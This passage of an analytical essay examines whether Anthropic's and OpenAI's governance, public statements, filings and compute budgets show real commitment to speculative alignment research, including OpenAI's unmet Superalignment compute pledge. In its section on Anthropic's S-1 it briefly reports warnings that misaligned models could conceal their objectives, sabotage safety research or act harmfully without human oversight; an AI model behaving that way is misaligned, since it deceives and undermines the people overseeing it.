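How the trust could end is harder to establish. Its design lets shareholders overrule it. Anthropic's legal advisers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that this would take a supermajority of stockholders, and that the required share would grow over time as the technology became more powerful. They presented the provision as a protection for investors in what they called a modest experiment. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust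 is powerless* treated it as a weakness in the structure. Anthropic hadn't published the terms, and so hadn't shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) examined the certificate of incorporation as it stood shortly before the share sale and found no clause that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. Any way of dissolving the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not made public. After the S-1 came out, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the full text that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

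The employees' part in this comes from their Class E stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described before the filing as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the mission guardian survives as long as either the founders or the staff want it to. This protects it well from outside investors, who can't remove it without both groups' agreement, but much less from a change of mind inside the company.

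### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave the best-known account of why a company might lose its social purpose. They argue that public companies tend to shed their social commitments over time, even when most shareholders would rather keep them, and they call this process "amoral drift."

Takeovers can lead a company to adopt a harmful practice that many of its shareholders oppose. Suppose a shareholder owns 1,000 shares in a company that avoids some profitable but harmful practice. A bidder who intends to adopt the practice offers $10 a share more than the market price, so she would gain $10,000 by selling. She would give up $50,000 to prevent the harm, so if she owned the whole company, she would refuse. But as one of many thousands of owners, she has perhaps a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome,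 so refusing is worth only 1/100,000 × $50,000, or 50 cents, to her. She sells, and so do the other shareholders who think as she does.

Directors can anticipate a takeover bid, so they adopt the profitable practice themselves to keep a bidder away. Many would do so without any bidder, because they believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above the directors' advisers' valuation of the company that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than shareholder value.

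Speculative alignment research is an obvious target for a bidder of this kind, since cutting it saves money at once and no customer would notice for years. Hart and Zingales suggest several defences, including a social purpose in the charter, shares with unequal votes, and a board like that of a charitable foundation. Anthropic has some version of each. The founders' votes matter most here, because a bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote. Founders who know that their decision settles the matter have a strong reason to act on their values, unlike the owner of 1,000 shares.

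*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these defences guard against ordinary shareholders, while the main danger to an AI company's mission comes from "superstakeholders", who have a large stake in its future profits and also supply something it can't do without. They include employees with stock and the cloud and chip companies. The chapter's main example is OpenAI's nonprofit board, which tried to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 but had to give way to staff and Microsoft despite having full legal control.

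Anthropic's suppliers have become more important since then. By Zinner's count, five of the seven companies that bought stock privately alongside the public offering already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their shares carry no general vote, but their contracts give them rights, such as a say in when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses rent payments. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Zinner adds that none of this proves that a supplier has used its position to pressure the company. But whatever the trustees think, Anthropic has to pay bills of that size from revenue or new investment.

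### Weiss's doubts and the case for the defence

Weiss goes further and doubts that such structures protect the public at all. He argues that outside guardians may have the formal votes, but investors, suppliers and founders have the money, computing power and knowledge. Even a guardian who cares only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail. Guardians also know less about the technology than the people they oversee, so they may misjudge which risks are real even if they have no conflict of interest.

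The second of these points matters for speculative research, which depends heavily on estimates of how likely a problem is. Of Anthropic's four current trustees, one runs a health charity, one runs a national security think tank, one chaired the Federal Reserve, and one studies physics at Harvard. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds can tell whether a chief executive is honest with the board, but they are less likely to notice that a team working on scalable oversight has half the compute it needs.

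Weiss is also sceptical of profit caps. A large technology company that invests in an AI developer often wants early access to its models or a customer for its chips, and a cap on its shares doesn't limit either benefit. Caps can even make investors more cautious. For example, an investor whose returns are capped at 100 times the original investment might hold a stake that has already grown 90-fold. A risky project has an even chance of raising the stake to 200 times the investment or reducing it to 60. The average result is 130, so without a cap the investor would approve the project. The cap cuts the better result to 100 and the average to 80, so the investor refuses. Long-odds research is this kind of project, so OpenAI's caps may have weakened the business case for some of the work they were supposed to protect.

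His remaining objection is that a special legal form is mostly unnecessary. Directors of an ordinary company may already spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it serves shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely question them. This is convincing for research budgets, which the directors of any AI company could justify this way, but less so for takeovers, as Gadinis's Twitter example shows.

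Weiss also fears that unusual structures will scare off capital and talent. Anthropic is a poor example, since Zinner puts its proceeds from the offering and the private sale at about $117 billion after fees. An AI company growing as fast as Anthropic may be able to raise money on terms that investors would reject from other companies. In that case, Weiss would still be right about the smaller startups he has in mind.

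Defenders of these structures can also point to foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research that found these companies fairly profitable and better able to keep to a mission, especially where the foundation's directors stay separate from management. The same research found that the companies do best when those directors think of themselves as something like owners. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which do little to encourage that attitude, although trustees can renew their terms without limit.

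OpenAI's conversion gives the defenders a better argument. The attorneys general could bargain over the terms because a charity controlled the business. Aprill thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. The board had failed to use its formal right successfully in 2023, but that right still had value two years later, when public officials insisted on it. Some critics think guardians are too weak, but the law professor Jesse Fried complained to Fortune (2026) that the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's could do whatever they wanted at its owner's expense.

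### What the documents reveal about motive

Founders can have reasons other than a mission for keeping control of a company after it goes public. Of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic's Class F share would suit both founders who wanted to protect alignment research and founders who simply wanted to stay in charge.

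Anthropic's trust is better evidence of conviction. The founders gave up board seats to people with no financial interest in the company. A purely profit-seeking founder would do that only if the good opinion of staff, customers and regulators was worth more than the seats, which it may have been. The founders also gave up less control than it appears, since they can block the trust's choice for the deciding seat and need only the employees' help to overrule the trust. A promise is stronger evidence when it is harder to cancel, and OpenAI kept its caps on profit only until they became a problem for investors.

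OpenAI's Charter is evidence of what its leaders thought in 2018, before most of the money came. Anthropic's share classes keep the same people in control for years, which a statement of principles can't do. The research will probably keep its funding as long as those people believe it matters, but if they change their minds, the same 50.1% will keep others from reversing the cuts. The leadership-change test may also be impossible to apply to Anthropic for a long time, because five of the seven founders would have to leave before the share lapsed.

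The law on public benefit corporations permits directors to fund speculative alignment research but does not require them to. It lets them give other people's benefit almost any weight w between 0 and 1. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Under Anthropic's stated purpose, a board could defend spending billions on research with no foreseeable return. It could also defend closing the programme and putting the compute into its next model, by arguing that humanity benefits most when a responsible company stays at the frontier.

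## What leaders say and what they have given up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's, have written for years that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. If they mean it, their conviction could explain much of what their companies spend on speculative alignment research. But a chief executive who cared only about profit would also have good reason to write this, because such warnings attract researchers who worry about AI and reassure nervous customers.

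### How much a statement can show

How far a statement should change an observer's mind depends on how much more often leaders with conviction make it than leaders without. In symbols,

odds of conviction afterwards = odds beforehand × P(statement, given conviction) / P(statement, given none).

Suppose an observer thinks a leader is as likely to have conviction as not. If 95% of leaders with conviction would call AI safety essential, and 90% of leaders without it would too, hearing a leader say so raises the probability of conviction from 50% to 51%. A decision that gives up a lot of money is more informative. If 60% of leaders with conviction would make it and only 20% of the others would, the probability rises from 50% to 75%. These percentages are invented, but the first pair is probably realistic for most public remarks about safety. A slogan that sells very well might even be more common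 among leaders without conviction, in which case hearing it should lower the estimate.

A leader's statement is more credible if the leader made it before it was profitable to say, if it puts off people whose money the leader wants, or if a court can punish the leader for lying.

### Statements to the public

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it expected AI to have a very large effect soon, thought nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well, and admitted that it couldn't tell how hard the problem would be. It therefore planned research for easy, intermediate and very hard versions of the problem. In the hardest version, nobody can make such systems safe, and the research is meant to demonstrate this and raise the alarm. Such a finding would cost an AI company sales, so expected payoff doesn't easily explain why a company would look for it, although the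 essay set no budget for the research.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the theory behind Anthropic's founding, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would publish its safety methods so that other companies could adopt them, and its good practices would attract talented staff and push rivals to match them. He writes that many recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

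Both explanations fit this account. Publishing a method so that rivals will use it lowers the share of the benefit that Anthropic captures, which a profit-seeker would try to avoid. But recruits who choose Anthropic for its safety practices are a return on the money it spent on those practices, and Amodei thinks this return is large. Once every rival has copied a practice, it no longer attracts recruits, so what Anthropic then does with it would be better evidence of its motives than the essay is.

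Older statements are somewhat better evidence. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, Altman had no AI company to promote when he wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei says he began working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, and he published a paper on the subject that year. Both men probably believed what they wrote, but that is weak evidence of how they set budgets a decade later.

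Altman's later writing is harder to interpret. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), he argued that OpenAI should release a series of increasingly powerful systems so that society could adapt and the company could learn from each one. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* repeats the argument under the name "iterative deployment". The argument may well be right, but it recommends what a company with a product to sell would do anyway, so it can't help an observer tell the two kinds of leader apart.

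Calls for regulation have the same weakness. Amodei wants a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast companies use AI to build better AI. A leader who cared about safety would want such rules to bind everyone, but so would one who wanted to slow competitors or replace a patchwork of state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a leaked draft bill of Anthropic's would override so much state law that it might be no better than no bill.

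### Statements to investors

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 cover risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei’s reputation* (Nolan, 2026). The company told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside Anthropic had raised this concern. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) also quotes the company's warning that AI systems might take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, and its admission that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got round some of them.

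These warnings that the technology might end humanity are unusual in a share sale and seem to go against the company's interest, but a leader without any conviction might have signed nearly the same ones on legal advice. American shareholders can sue over serious risks that a company left out of such a filing, so its lawyers have a reason to list too many.

One of Anthropic's warnings strengthens the payoff explanation. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and the company warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. It also expects that alignment may become harder to measure as models get better at concealing their objectives. Research on supervising such models would protect Anthropic's own operations, so the company would capture more of the benefit than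 it could when models only answered customers' questions.

However, Anthropic also warned investors that insurers, perhaps even the whole industry together, might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic accident. As Trout argued, a company captures little of the benefit from preventing losses that large.

Nolan also reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Recorded estimates like this could help outsiders separate conviction as belief from conviction as value. The p in the funding rule is a different probability, because it also depends on whether the research would work.

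Some investors have heard that safety helps sales. *Meet the father of Claude*, on the investment site inter.capital, attributes Anthropic's popularity with banks, law firms, defence customers and hospitals to its legal form, its governance trust and its steady output of safety research. Buyers in these industries check a supplier's governance before signing a contract. The site is a weak source and doesn't separate the effect of the research from that of the trust. A hospital's purchasing department might care whether Claude's answers are reliable and explainable, but is unlikely to care how to supervise a system that doesn't exist yet. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, by contrast, predicts that some investors might value the stock less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

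The S-1's tone suggests that Anthropic's managers shared some of this worry. Mowshowitz found that the filing presents alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If management had expected investors to reward sacrifices for safety, it would have advertised them. Playing them down makes sense if management thought investors would see them as a cost, so the filing's tone is mild evidence against the payoff explanation.

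Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A month later, Amodei asked lawmakers to limit the speed of this process. These positions are compatible because he objects to models building their successors without human involvement or understanding, and Anthropic already uses AI for many smaller research tasks. Still, the need to slow down was emphasized mainly to the public, while investors heard more about the need to go faster.

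### Testimony in *Musk v. Altman*

Sworn testimony deserves more weight than an essay because a witness who lies in court can go to prison. In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of illegally betraying its nonprofit origins. The most relevant testimony came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In a video deposition heard in May 2026, she said Sam Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she thought he was telling the truth. She also said he had not always been candid with her in 2023 and had set other executives against each other.

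If Murati is right, Altman misled a colleague because he wanted to release a product without a safety check, which would be evidence that he put less weight on safety than his essays suggest. She had reasons to view him unfavorably, since she briefly replaced him in November 2023 and now runs another AI company. Her testimony also concerns the review of a finished model. A leader in a hurry to ship might skip that review and still pay for long-term research, which doesn't delay a launch.

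Musk's lawsuit also made public a May 2015 email in which Altman told him that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Altman wasn't writing for investors or the public, so the email is better evidence than an essay would be that he once took the danger of AI seriously. Anthropic later used Altman's argument to justify building powerful AI, and the argument supports founding a company whether the motive is safety or ambition.

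### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could provide at the time, so it delayed pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no accident or security breach had prompted the decision.

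The financial cost of the six-week delay can only be estimated roughly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion for six weeks. If a new model would have raised revenue by 20%, a figure invented for illustration, the delay would postpone about $1.6 billion of sales. Anthropic would recover part of this by using the chips reserved for the new model to serve customers or run experiments in the meantime. Losing time to rivals may matter more. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

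The effect on the danger is much smaller. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues, so when pre-training begins in January, it can use whatever the researchers have learned since November.

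A delay can therefore be expensive for Anthropic and still do little for everyone else. The expense matters more than the benefit as evidence of motive, but a leader who wanted to reduce the danger would prefer sacrifices that achieve more. The same essay contains one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland's group expects that keeping this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The group thinks the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants lawmakers to require would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

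Anthropic may also gain from the delay. Better security protects its most valuable property from theft, and a company that has slowed voluntarily is in a stronger position to ask for a law that would slow its rivals. Amodei says the measures demonstrate his legislative principles.

Most of this is safety work on the next model. The part closest to speculative research is a staffing change. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Good researchers are scarce and rivals compete for them, so Anthropic could be giving up more by moving them than by the delay. Dearnaley doesn't say how many are moving, and they may spend their time on the model due in January.

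CA23, whose *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) appeared the day before the announcement, would see the delay as part of a plan. CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that it intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. If so, a small alignment budget today doesn't prove indifference, because the company is saving its largest sacrifice for later. This reading is hard to test before the pause, because a company with this plan would make many of the same decisions as one that only wants to win. CA23 also doubts that Anthropic will have even a month's lead to use.

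### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In the original version, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told *Time* that stopping while Anthropic's competitors carried on would help nobody. The new version replaces the promise with public goals and regular reports on risk.

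In this case, Anthropic gave up the promise itself. Keeping it might have forced the company to stop training for months or years while competitors took its customers. Withdrawing it removed that risk but hurt the company's reputation somewhat. A leader seeking profit would have withdrawn the promise, and so would one who thought the mission depended on staying at the frontier. The promise covered safeguards for models in general and did not reserve anything for long-term research.

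In November, Anthropic delayed a training run without the rest of the industry, although it no longer had to pause. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that it would not slow down alone. Leaders who do more than they have told investors they will do are probably acting on conviction. But they chose a delay of a few weeks and could end it whenever they liked, and the old rule might have required a much longer one.

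A change to the roadmap that came with the new policy is more directly relevant to speculative work. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic moved the target date for the opening phase of one roadmap goal, "Moonshot R&D", from 15 May to 30 September. It wanted the staff and money for a broader programme of safety improvements, which it expected to do more good. Early discussions had also left it sceptical that isolated computer networks, one idea under consideration, would be practical within one or two years. The goal concerns computer security rather than alignment, but it involved the same choice between a distant project and a nearer one. Anthropic delayed the project with longer odds in favour of other safety work, so it wasn't choosing profit over safety.

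### The Pentagon's terms and other refused sales

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because those purposes would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Nolan reports, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

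Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, only about 1% of the company's third-quarter revenue. The wider consequences could cost far more. Anthropic lost the rest of the federal government as a customer and warned investors that private customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. It could not have known how far the government would go, but it had clear warning that refusing would be expensive.

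A refusal might also please employees who would resign over weapons work, and customers who fear American surveillance. But the company had little reason to expect these gains to outweigh the harm from a dispute with its own government, so the refusal is probably the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up money for something they value. It isn't evidence that they will do so for alignment research, because someone could object strongly to surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are possible now, while thinking that AI will never escape human control.

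Amodei has defended his record with other examples. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away Chinese-controlled companies. The delay cost Anthropic four months of general sales of a system that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. It also spared the company the blame it might have faced if criminals had used Mythos while its safeguards were weak. Refusing the Chinese-controlled customers gave up revenue and may have earned some goodwill in Washington. Amodei's stated reason for such decisions is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which is a political conviction with no direct connection to alignment.

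### What companies spend

A company can make all these sacrifices and still spend almost nothing on speculative alignment research. The best evidence would be its budget, but outsiders know only parts of it.

The clearest payment for speculative work is OpenAI's grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, created the fund, which totals more than £27 million. OpenAI is providing about a fifth of that. Most projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and their subjects include game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. OpenAI has no say in which projects receive money.

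OpenAI says it wants to support ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, and work that would still matter if today's main methods stop working on more powerful systems. That is close to a definition of speculative research. Much of its internal alignment work goes into methods that keep pace with its models, and these methods need compute and access that outsiders lack. This division of labour is efficient. It also fits what Arora and colleagues would predict, that a profit-seeking company keeps the research its own engineers can use and leaves the rest to others.

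OpenAI can expect to capture very little of the benefit from research it neither chooses nor owns, so its $7.5 million grant must have bought goodwill or reflected some concern for others. The grant is too small to be much evidence of either. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate $7.5 million would last about three hours.

The OpenAI Foundation has promised far more. At the time of the October 2025 restructuring, it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it called technical solutions to AI resilience. Resilience covers broad protection against AI's harms, much as cybersecurity protects internet users. The Foundation announced no separate amount for alignment research, and it could honour the whole commitment without funding any. Because it is a charity, its gifts are also weak evidence of what the business would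 pay for.

The largest figures concern compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among customers, research on more capable systems and research on safety. To do more safety research, the company has to take compute from one of the other two uses. Gan collected estimates of how much compute companies use for each purpose to work out which of these to cut.

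| Company and period | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research and development, as a share of compute spending | About 75% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Research and development, as a share of compute spending | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Research and development, as a share of compute spending | About 60% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Compute spending outside paying customers | At least 62% |
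| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Compute spending outside paying customers | At least 73% |
| Anthropic, 13–20 July 2026 | Safety research, as a share of research and development compute | About 6% |

Gan inferred the 73% from the financial statements in Anthropic's S-1. Compute for paying customers was at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so everything else came to at least 73%. That remainder includes training new models, experiments to make them more capable, Anthropic's own use of Claude, and serving free users, as well as some safety work, so it doesn't measure how much Anthropic spends on safety.

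The figure does show that Anthropic gives up sales to do research. The company told investors that customers have usually wanted more compute than it had, and Gan concludes that Anthropic values another unit of research compute more than the revenue from selling it. The payoff explanation predicts most of this for a company that expects better models to earn more later. Gan notes that research compute is valuable to Anthropic partly because it helps the company stay ahead of its rivals.

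Only the last row of the table measures safety, and the 6% is probably too low. Anthropic called it a conservative estimate, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company did not count work that improves both safety and capabilities, or the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. It also said that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share of the chips can support a larger share of the researchers. A theorist working on debate, for example, may need almost no compute.

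If research accounted for 60% of the $5.56 billion Anthropic spent in the second quarter, as it did of the 2025 total, 6% of that research spending would be about $200 million. Even if research had accounted for all of it, the figure would be only about $330 million. This rough estimate applies one week's chip time in July to the previous quarter's spending, leaves out salaries, and doesn't show how much of the money went to future systems. But $200 million is enough for a serious programme, and far more than Anthropic would need to spend to produce a few well-publicised papers.

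Anthropic had a policy reason for publishing the estimate, which appeared days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is one of the easiest parts of AI research to verify. Regular figures would also make the leadership-change test much easier to apply.

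No frontier company publishes such figures regularly. Anthropic's one-week estimate relies, as Gan notes, on best-effort labels for each job. The company's audited accounts can't provide a better estimate, because it plans its compute as a single pool and doesn't assess each workload separately. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute was a promise about future use, not a record of past use. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to monitor their models' alignment and accept independent audits. According to Gan, the accord does not set any amount of compute for safety research.

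## OpenAI's safety teams through changes of leadership

OpenAI offers more material for the leadership-change test than any other frontier company. Several people who argued for safety research there have left since 2020, and the company closed or reorganised a safety team around the time of most of these departures. These sponsors all worked under Sam Altman, who has been chief executive since 2019 apart from five days in November 2023. A new chief executive's beliefs therefore cannot explain why a programme shrank after a sponsor left. Either that sponsor had been persuading Altman and his deputies to pay for the work, or something else changed at about the same time.

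### Anthropic's founders and the November 2023 crisis

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until the end of 2020, when he left to found Anthropic with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark and several other colleagues. OpenAI's alignment research continued without them. Jan Leike, one of the inventors of RLHF, joined in early 2021 to lead it, and a year later the company released InstructGPT. Conviction and expected payoff can both explain why the research continued. OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep funding it, since RLHF was about to improve its product, and it had also replaced one group of researchers who believed in the work with another.

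In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. The board's stated reason, quoted by Harrison Dupré, was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib writes that the directors did not trust Altman to share information relevant to safety, although their public statement didn't mention safety.

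Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman and told him the news. After most of the staff threatened to leave, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever and several other directors involved left the board. Sutskever also co-led the Superalignment team, which ran OpenAI's most ambitious programme of speculative alignment research.

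### The pledge of 20%

OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, four months before the crisis, with Sutskever and Leike in charge. The team worked on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade. The company admitted that it had no way to control such a system. It gave the team four years to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, and then run that system on vast amounts of compute to solve the rest of the problem. The work was speculative, since neither the automated researcher nor the systems it would study existed.

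AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports Leike's comment that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined Superalignment. Those researchers were already training models with human feedback, and training them to help human evaluators and to do alignment research themselves. Counting every member of Superalignment as an addition would therefore overstate how much OpenAI's alignment research grew in 2023.

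The compute was a more substantial addition. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem, and Leike wrote that 20% was not a small amount. The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Because the company was buying chips as fast as it could, this was much less than a fifth of everything it would own. The South China Morning Post nevertheless reported that the effort would take up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

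The team did not know what the promise meant. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

Invented numbers can show how much these readings differ. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its total capacity doubled every year, reaching 800 units in the fourth year and 1,500 over all four years.

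| What the pledge might have meant | Share of all compute in year 1 | Share in year 4 | Share over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything OpenAI has, as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 chips every year | 20% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 chips every year | 5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% of the July 2023 chips for three years, then 17% | 1% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

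Under the most generous reading, the research gets fifteen times as much compute as under either of the two least generous ones. If OpenAI meant the reading in the last row, a team that received 1% in its first year would have had no grounds for complaint until the fourth year.

The wording also left open who would receive the compute. OpenAI dedicated it to aligning superintelligence, and said it expected many teams to contribute to work ranging from developing new methods to scaling them up for deployment. The announcement treated the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate work. But the two kinds of work overlap, and outsiders would have struggled to check where OpenAI divided them. A company gives up very little by making a promise that nobody can measure, so the pledge is weaker evidence of conviction than the 20% figure suggests.

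### The refused requests for chips

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with Superalignment's work, and all said that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Kahn does not report how much the team did receive. It had to rely on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which was reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between budget meetings, but leaders routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among the executives who made the decisions.

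The team still produced some research, including its main paper on weak-to-strong generalization, published in December 2023. In the paper's experiments, a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the much larger GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 could reach roughly the level of GPT-3.5, far better than its supervisor. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

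That same month, OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers working on aligning superhuman systems. OpenAI apparently found it easier to give up money than chips, which it also needed to train and run its products.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said access to compute got worse after the November crisis, while another said the problems had existed from the beginning. Both accounts could be accurate, since a shortage that began in July could have worsened in the winter, but the difference matters a good deal to the leadership-change test.

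These people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back shares from former employees who publicly criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Leike therefore appeared to be risking a lot of money by criticising the company openly, which makes him more believable. Sutskever's parting remark that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI is much weaker evidence. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

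### Which came first, the shortage or the departures

Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining members of Superalignment, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and would reassign them. A simple comparison of April with June would fit the conviction explanation well, because the programme ended after its sponsors left.

But the compute shortage came before the resignations. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports Leike's statement that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time before the breaking point. He also wrote that his team had been struggling for compute for months. Because the lack of funding helped cause his departure, May 2024 is a poor date for a before-and-after comparison.

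November 2023 is a better date for the end of Sutskever's leadership of the team than May 2024, when he formally left OpenAI. Kahn's sources said that he had no access to the team's work after Thanksgiving and played no part in directing it, though some reports had him leading it remotely. They also thought he was the only member with enough influence inside the company to win arguments over compute. If five of the six sources are right, OpenAI lost an influential sponsor and the compute shortage then got worse, as we would expect if founder conviction explains the funding.

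Even this comparison depends on very little evidence, because OpenAI can have held only one or two quarterly budget reviews between July and late November, too few to show how it normally treated the team. If the shortage went back to July, Sutskever could not get the chips either, even while he had a seat on the board. The pledge would then never have reflected what the executives who allocated compute intended.

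Salib thought OpenAI had probably meant what it said about catastrophic risk, because companies don't normally advertise that their products might kill everyone. A team of about 25 skilled researchers is also more than a publicity stunt requires. Perhaps the people who wrote the pledge meant it, but the people who ran the compute budget had other priorities.

Altman and Brockman replied publicly to Leike that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model, and they asked for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theory about making future ones safe.

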